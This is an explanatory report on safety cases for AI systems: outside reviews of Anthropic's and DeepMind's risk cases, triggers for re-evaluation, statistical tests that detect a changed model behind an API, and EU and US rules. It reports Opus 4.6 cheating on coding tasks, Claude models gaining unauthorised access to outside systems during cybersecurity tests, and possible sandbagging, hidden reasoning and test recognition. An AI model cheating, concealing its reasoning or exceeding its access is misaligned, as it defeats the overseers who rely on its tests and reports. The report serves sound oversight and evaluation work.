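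The reviewers turned their strongest objections into three counter-cases. They argued that the tests can't establish the absence of an ability, partly because nothing rules out sandbagging, and that DeepMind never specified the human oversight on which its case relies. They also argued that DeepMind offered no evidence of how it designs, checks and manages its work, which regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine require in addition to product tests.

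The reviewers judged the case as if it supported a decision to deploy, which may not have been its purpose. The missing system description and hazard analysis are serious faults by that standard, but would be ordinary omissions in a research paper. The CrowdStrike incident and the weak link between tests and deployment are problems either way, because they affect whether the argument is right. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit about its structure and defeaters, and say that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

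### The pilot sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 as very low but not negligible. The report was practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. It covers nine routes to catastrophic sabotage, including poisoning the training data of future AI models and sabotaging decisions inside governments. Its argument relies on three general claims: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

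METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests and answers to follow-up questions. It also filled in an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on and asked the company to confirm or deny.

One of these assumptions was that training had not penalised the AI model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. Such a penalty could teach a model to keep the intention but stop writing it down, and anyone monitoring the reasoning would then see less than they thought. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report to correct an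 error that no reader could have found from the published text.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't conceal a complicated plan, but METR thought the model might be able to hold a bad goal, or notice a test, without any written reasoning. If so, the alignment tests could be less trustworthy than Anthropic believed. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, and thought the model was too limited to pose a significant sabotage risk in any case.

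METR also questioned the evidence that Anthropic's auditors could detect misalignment. The auditors had found faults that researchers deliberately trained into test models, but those faults were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them is weak evidence that the auditors would catch a rare or subtle one.

Anthropic and METR also disagreed about a scheming AI model's motives. Anthropic thought such a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because the company would then give it fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that a model might accept fewer chances now in order to mislead researchers about the trend and wait for a better opportunity.

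An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. The totals fell because Anthropic had changed the report or answered the objections.

METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. It planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, which remain unpublished.

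### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026: a very low but not negligible risk. It now gave eight routes to catastrophe and four general claims. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers rated each claim:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| AI models trained with its current methods are relatively unlikely to have coherent dangerous goals | sufficient | yes |
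| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | sufficient | yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | significant issues | uncertain |
| Its limits in hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring | significant issues | yes |

The claim that the assessment found nothing is reassuring only if Opus 4.6 could not have hidden what the assessors were looking for, and METR wasn't convinced of that. The tests relied heavily on scenarios that the model might recognise as artificial, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how recognising them affects its behaviour.

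Opus 4.6 had also misbehaved in ways that the assessment didn't prevent or explain. While measuring the length of software tasks that Opus 4.6 can complete, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated. It had found five for Opus 4.5, but its methods for detecting cheating weren't identical. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. None of this shows that Opus 4.6 has a coherent dangerous goal, but METR thought it plausible that similar or worse behaviour remained undiscovered.

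METR again had broad access. It read the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, along with a draft internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Some of the private information helped Anthropic's case. METR at first lacked information about whether training tasks reward an AI model for seeking power, and it rated this gap as significant. Anthropic then described how it had scanned the tasks for such incentives, and METR reduced the issue to minor, though it also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks.

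Other private information weakened the case. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe because it resembled Opus 4.5. After learning how scale and training had changed between the two models, METR thought the differences might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to be strong evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe. METR also heard that Anthropic's SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6's true score was probably lower than the published one. A lower score on that sabotage test is good news, but the problems made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

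After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. METR (2026) still recommends its original review, because that review assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR would have been less confident without that evidence, which a company doesn't yet have when it is deciding whether to release a model.

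### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models pose a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. Most of its tests had become too easy to measure the limits of these models, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether modest improvements to the software around Opus 4.6 could let it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so.

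For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with employees, an internal review and some results from its monitoring of the pace of AI research. METR found several problems with the survey.

The most reassuring answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 employees had believed the chance was 40%, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody thought the AI model met the threshold.

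Five of the 16 at first gave more worrying answers. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries, but following up on only the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring.

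METR also got the count wrong. In its March review of the sabotage report, it wrote that all five employees changed their answers. It found the mistake only when it reviewed the survey a second time. By April it had learned from Anthropic that one of the five never directly answered the question, so fifteen employees had ended up at "unlikely".

METR also thought the survey asked about the wrong threshold, because ruling out full automation would not rule out dangerously fast AI progress. Progress could speed up enormously if AI models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction.

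METR (2026) writes that, given only the evidence in the original report, it "would likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to describe the assumed software improvements as "modest". These corrections would make the report more accurate but would not make the survey stronger evidence.

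### Reviews in autumn 2026

METR has since reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) covers a section in which Anthropic makes eight main claims. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

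The November review was much more thorough. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's AI models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

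Readers can check little of the reasoning behind METR's broader findings on research speed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative so that it wouldn't help other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

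METR's involvement also led Anthropic to an incident it had missed. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found those cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, they found a fourth case in a set that the search had overlooked.

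The fourth case happened during a test in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report that February and March, it drew some reassurance from the absence of major incidents in public use. The January case does not contradict that absence, but it shows how much such an argument depends on how thoroughly people have looked for incidents. In its 2025 review, METR had advised Anthropic to do more to find and document them. After the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

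METR had accepted the rating of "very low" for sabotage risk in both of its earlier reviews. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raises the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents.

### What access adds, and what independence adds

A reviewer with access can discover factual errors. METR's questions led to corrections to the answer about training pressure and to the survey count, and neither error was visible in the published documents. The reviewers of DeepMind's case lacked this access, so when they found no hazard analysis, they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had never done one or had not published it.

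A reviewer with access still relies on the company to answer honestly. As precautions, METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the checklist answers, interviewed an employee separately, and asked whether any whistleblower had raised concerns about the report. These steps would make lying riskier, but they probably wouldn't stop a company determined to mislead its reviewers.

As a condition of access, Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report and the February Risk Report. It vetoed neither, and METR says that no redaction affected its main conclusions. A veto can still distort the public record, even without edits, because only the reviews the company allows are published. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants to limit the company's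 control over future reviews to redactions.

The reviewers of DeepMind's case didn't need permission to publish. They were also freer to question the case's starting point, because they weren't mainly responding to a developer's list of claims. They asked what the document was for and who would use the system, and they drew on other industries for their standards and counter-examples. METR mostly assessed Anthropic's claims one by one, though it sometimes went beyond Anthropic's framework, for example by pointing out that the Opus 4.6 argument would weaken if another major AI developer used Claude at scale.

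A reviewer with access can also build its own assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. This approach gives the reviewer both access and the freedom to choose the questions, but the companies still decide whether to participate.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report and thinks it should next time. A reviewer appointed by such a body would depend less on the goodwill of the staff whose work is being reviewed.

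The two groups also answered different questions, which partly explains why one sounds so much harsher. The reviewers of DeepMind's case asked whether the document justified its conclusion. METR asked that too, but its final verdict was about whether the conclusion was true, given everything it knew. In the review of the employee survey, the evidence was inadequate but the conclusion was probably right. A decision-maker who presumes that a system is unsafe until the safety case shows otherwise should send back a case with inadequate evidence, even if the system later turns out to be harmless.

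An outside review has to arrive in time to inform decisions about the model. The review of DeepMind's safety case came out 11 months after the case, long after its four-month forecast about successor models had expired. METR finished its first Opus 4.6 review about three weeks after receiving the report, but the model was already public. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster review is possible, how many rounds of questions and answers it would need, and what that would mean for involving reviewers earlier in development.

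## Deciding when a change reopens the case

A safety case describes one deployed system, and companies keep changing their systems after release. Repeating every test after every change would cost too much, but if a company ignores the changes, its safety case will no longer describe the system people are using.

### A note, a retest or a new case

The pharmacy chain can decide how much work a change needs by checking which claims the change affects. If no claim gets weaker, a note in the log is enough. If the argument still holds but some of its evidence comes from the old system, the chain has to repeat the tests behind that evidence. A change that introduces a new kind of harm needs a new case.

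| Change | Effect on the case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The chain adds a filter that replaces suspicious answers with a fixed message | the filter can't add dangerous doses | a note |
| The supplier compresses the AI model | the argument holds, but the graded answers came from the uncompressed version | a retest, with about 30,000 answers and no failures |
| Winter brings more questions about flu remedies | the test questions no longer resemble real ones | a retest with winter questions |
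| The supplier sends 60% of questions to its small AI model instead of 40% | the failure rate in the earlier example rises to one in 7,800 | the old routing or a weaker claim |
| The assistant starts placing orders | a wrong order is a harm that the claim never covered | a new case |

The amount of engineering behind a change is a poor guide to its importance. Someone can alter the routing by editing one number, and in the winter example nobody changes the system at all.

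### Three triggers

Rules for AI developers often refer to a "material change" or a "substantial modification" without saying how to measure one. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing such terms with three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | a benchmark score moves past a limit, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a dangerous ability appears for the first time | repeat the full evaluation |
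| Drift | answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a limit, for example in their meaning or in how reliably they follow a required format | update the documentation |
| Component | someone changes the system prompt, a filter, the routing, the tools, the search system that supplies documents, the computation allowed per answer, or the way the system splits text into tokens | log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

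The numerical limits are only illustrations, and choosing real ones would be difficult. Suppose the capability trigger requires a fall of five percentage points in refusals on 500 harmful requests. A model that went from answering one such request in 10,000 to one in 100 would be a hundred times as likely to answer one, but its refusal rate would fall by only about one point, too little to set off the trigger.

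The duty attached to the component trigger also looks too light. It would require only a log entry for the change in routing, even though that change breaks the pharmacy's claim. It would also have required only a log entry for the label that switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers for contractors, if anyone had known about it. Besides logging the change, a developer should check whether any claim in the safety case relies on the component, and retest if one does.

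A developer that knows the trigger tests can train its model to keep those scores steady while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the benchmarks regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they don't expect either to solve the problem completely. Developers can also get past a trigger unintentionally. If five successive updates each lower refusals by three points, the total fall is 15 points, but none reaches the five-point limit. To catch this, the developer has to compare each version with the last one that had a full evaluation, instead of with the version just before it.

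### What the companies' own policies say

The leading developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability triggers. The versions in force in November 2025 were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

Anthropic's version called for a full assessment when a new AI model was notably more capable than the last fully assessed one. It defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as well as more computation, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Because the comparison was with the last fully assessed model, several small improvements could together trigger a new assessment. Anthropic's newer Risk Reports cover several models at once.

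In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The later framework relies on regular testing and on alert thresholds set below the critical levels.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to including a component trigger. It calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. It also covers small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, but only if someone notices the gain. None of these rules would cover a change that makes refusals less reliable without affecting capabilities.

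### Updating the case from monitoring data

Monitoring after release can reveal changes that nobody announced. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes linking claims in a safety case to measurements that continue after release, a method borrowed from self-driving cars. When a measurement crosses its limit, software flags the claims that depend on it for people to review. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Change Control* describes a similar process for automated vehicles, in which data from the road can also expose gaps in the approval requirements.

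Suppose pharmacists grade 1,000 of the assistant's real answers every week. If an update raises the failure rate to one in 1,000, ten times the limit, they have a 63% chance of seeing a dangerous answer in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. But if the rate rises to one in 5,000, twice the limit, they will probably see no dangerous answers in the first three weeks. Weekly grading therefore detects large increases fairly quickly but can take much longer to detect small ones.

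Weeks without a dangerous answer also support the case. Over six months the pharmacists would grade 26,000 answers, and if none were dangerous, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers would be about one in 8,700. The chain wouldn't need an allowance for differences in version or test conditions, because the deployed system gave these answers to real customers. But if the supplier changed the AI model in the fourth month, only the last two or three months would count towards a bound for the new version.

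Such a system can update numbers automatically, but it can't add a claim the writers forgot, such as one about answers that are dangerous only in combination. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the initial argument has to be right, especially for the most severe risks.

### Keeping the tested and served systems linked

To notice a change, the chain needs an exact record of what it tested. It can request the AI model under a fixed identifier instead of an alias. It can also store content hashes, like Replicate's, for its own system prompt and filter settings. The program that publishes updates to the website can then recalculate the hashes and stop if any differ from those recorded in the safety case. The change log should record what changed and when, which claims the change affects, and who decided how to respond.

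The chain can't hash weights it never receives. Switching off sampling randomness doesn't solve this either. Abraham and Bucknall point out that it reduces the variation in one snapshot's answers but doesn't guarantee that the provider keeps serving the same snapshot.

Some changes also surprise the provider. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates caused altered system prompts to reach the chatbot Grok on X. That year, infrastructure bugs also made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even an honest change log would not have listed those bugs, so customers also need a way to detect changes from the answers alone.

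### Detecting a changed AI model from its answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical comparison of two sets of answers. One set comes from a trusted source, such as published weights or the same API at an earlier date, and the other from the API today. Their experiments used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each source.

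To compare two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. They then combine the average counts:

difference = (similarity within the trusted set) + (similarity within the new set) − 2 × (similarity between the sets)

Suppose two trusted answers match at eight positions out of 50 on average, as do two new ones, but a trusted answer and a new one match at only six. The difference is 8 + 8 − (2 × 6) = 4. It would be close to zero if all the answers came from the same system. To check whether 4 could be due to chance, the tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the difference. After many repetitions, the tester reports a change if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference at least as large as the original one.

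The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real change. The researchers altered five open AI models by compressing them to lower precision or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the training data, even when that data was computer code and the test prompts were encyclopedia text.

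The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the 11 differed more from the published weights than a completely different AI model would.

A tester with more access to the trusted AI model can use other methods. *DiFR* (2025) describes one in which the tester collects a single answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a copy they run themselves, then checks where the API's answer ranks in the copy's probabilities. This suits open AI models, because the tester needs the weights.

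#### Prompts that are nearly tied

Running Gao and colleagues' test every hour would be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues reduce the cost by looking only at the first word of each answer. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same word. For a few prompts, though, two words are so nearly tied that tiny variations in the computation let either appear. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of the two words appears.

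To find such prompts, they send short inputs to the API three times each and keep those whose responses don't all start with the same word. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check needs only three samples of each prompt, or 15 requests.

Suppose each of the five prompts has two equally likely first words in its response. If nothing has changed, three samples of one prompt start with the same word a quarter of the time, and this happens for all five prompts in only one check out of 1,024. If a change breaks all five ties, it happens in every check. Matching samples on all five prompts are therefore strong evidence of a change, but a customer who checked every hour would still get a false alarm about every six weeks, and so should wait to see whether the difference lasts.

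In tests on nine small open AI models, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 90% of the time, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At the same cost, a version of Gao and colleagues' test did so 61% of the time. When the only change was one step of fine-tuning on a single example, the new method still did so 87% of the time.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days. Eight changed and stayed changed for at least four days. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's change log, which recorded that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model now went to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The method needs suitable prompts, though, and a broader search of 131 endpoints found them on only 78%.

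The pharmacy can't determine from either test whether a change matters. A new graphics chip in the data centre could set off an alarm without making any answer more dangerous. A supplier could also switch off a filter that acts only on dangerous requests, and the first words of answers to harmless prompts would stay the same. A dishonest supplier could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old snapshot. The chain can question the supplier and start a retest when an alarm occurs, but it shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the failure rate has stayed the same.

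Developers' restrictions on benchmarking may prohibit even these checks. Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for people who test in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

### What the law requires when an AI model changes

#### The European Union

The EU's code of practice has the most detailed rules on changes. It is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can use it to comply with the AI Act. Under the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer writes a *model report* before release. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that explanation.

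The developer must update the report if it has reason to think that something has seriously weakened the explanation. Examples include:

- one of the listed conditions occurring;
- a material change in the AI model's abilities or behaviour, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer;
- a material change in how people use it;
- a serious incident or near miss, including one that involves a similar AI model;
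- new evidence that the original tests were misleading.

If a deliberate change to the AI model makes an update necessary, the developer has to finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. It may reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply, so the rule allows a partial retest. For its most capable models, the developer must also send the European AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one is less than a month from release. Every update needs a version number and a change log.

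A "similarly safe or safer" AI model is exempt from some of these duties, including the six-monthly update and testing by outside evaluators. The developer has to compare it with a reference model that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the code came out. The new model qualifies for a given risk if:

1. the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm;
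2. it scores no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk;
3. the developer knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

The third condition matters because a less capable AI model can still be less reliable at refusing harmful requests. But a developer that has barely looked for differences between the models will know of few. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped.

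#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A smaller company's report can be limited to basic details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

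The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a change qualifies. A developer could define the term narrowly and make many changes without a new report, though it has to follow whatever it has published. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same test of substantial modification. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that developers must again describe in their frameworks when a modification is large enough to count as substantial. One difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.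 This power might let the office define "substantial modification" more precisely.

Illinois also requires a report for substantially modified models. Large developers must have an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later. Neither California nor New York requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the developer must provide unredacted versions of its published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the developer must then publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

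DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as a check on whether the developer complies with the law's safety framework requirements. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. Annual audits are also infrequent compared with the updates they cover. If a developer released updates as often as DeepSeek changed the AI model behind deepseek-chat, about six would come out between audits.

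### Approving changes in advance

In 2022, Congress explicitly authorised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some changes to medical devices before manufacturers make them. For instance, a manufacturer of software that finds fractures on X-rays might want to retrain it whenever hospitals buy new scanners. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application if they pass the agreed tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

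The approach suits fracture software because the software has one intended use and doctors can label the right answers. The pass mark might be finding 95% of fractures, and a few hundred X-rays can check that reasonably well. A developer that retrains a general-purpose AI model can't list all the abilities the training might add, and the failures that matter most are too rare for a few hundred tests to detect reliably. The legal comparison also fails, because the three state laws require developers to publish information but not to get a regulator's approval for the first version or for a plan to change it.

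The method could still work for a narrow part of an AI system. The pharmacy chain might agree with its auditor that a new version of the dose filter can go live if it blocks all 300 dangerous answers in a stored set. That result would give an upper bound of 1%, with 95% confidence, on the share of similar answers that the filter misses. The chain would have to replace the set regularly and hide it from the people who adjust the filter. Otherwise they would gradually fit the filter to those 300 answers, and passing the test would be weak evidence that it blocks other dangerous answers.
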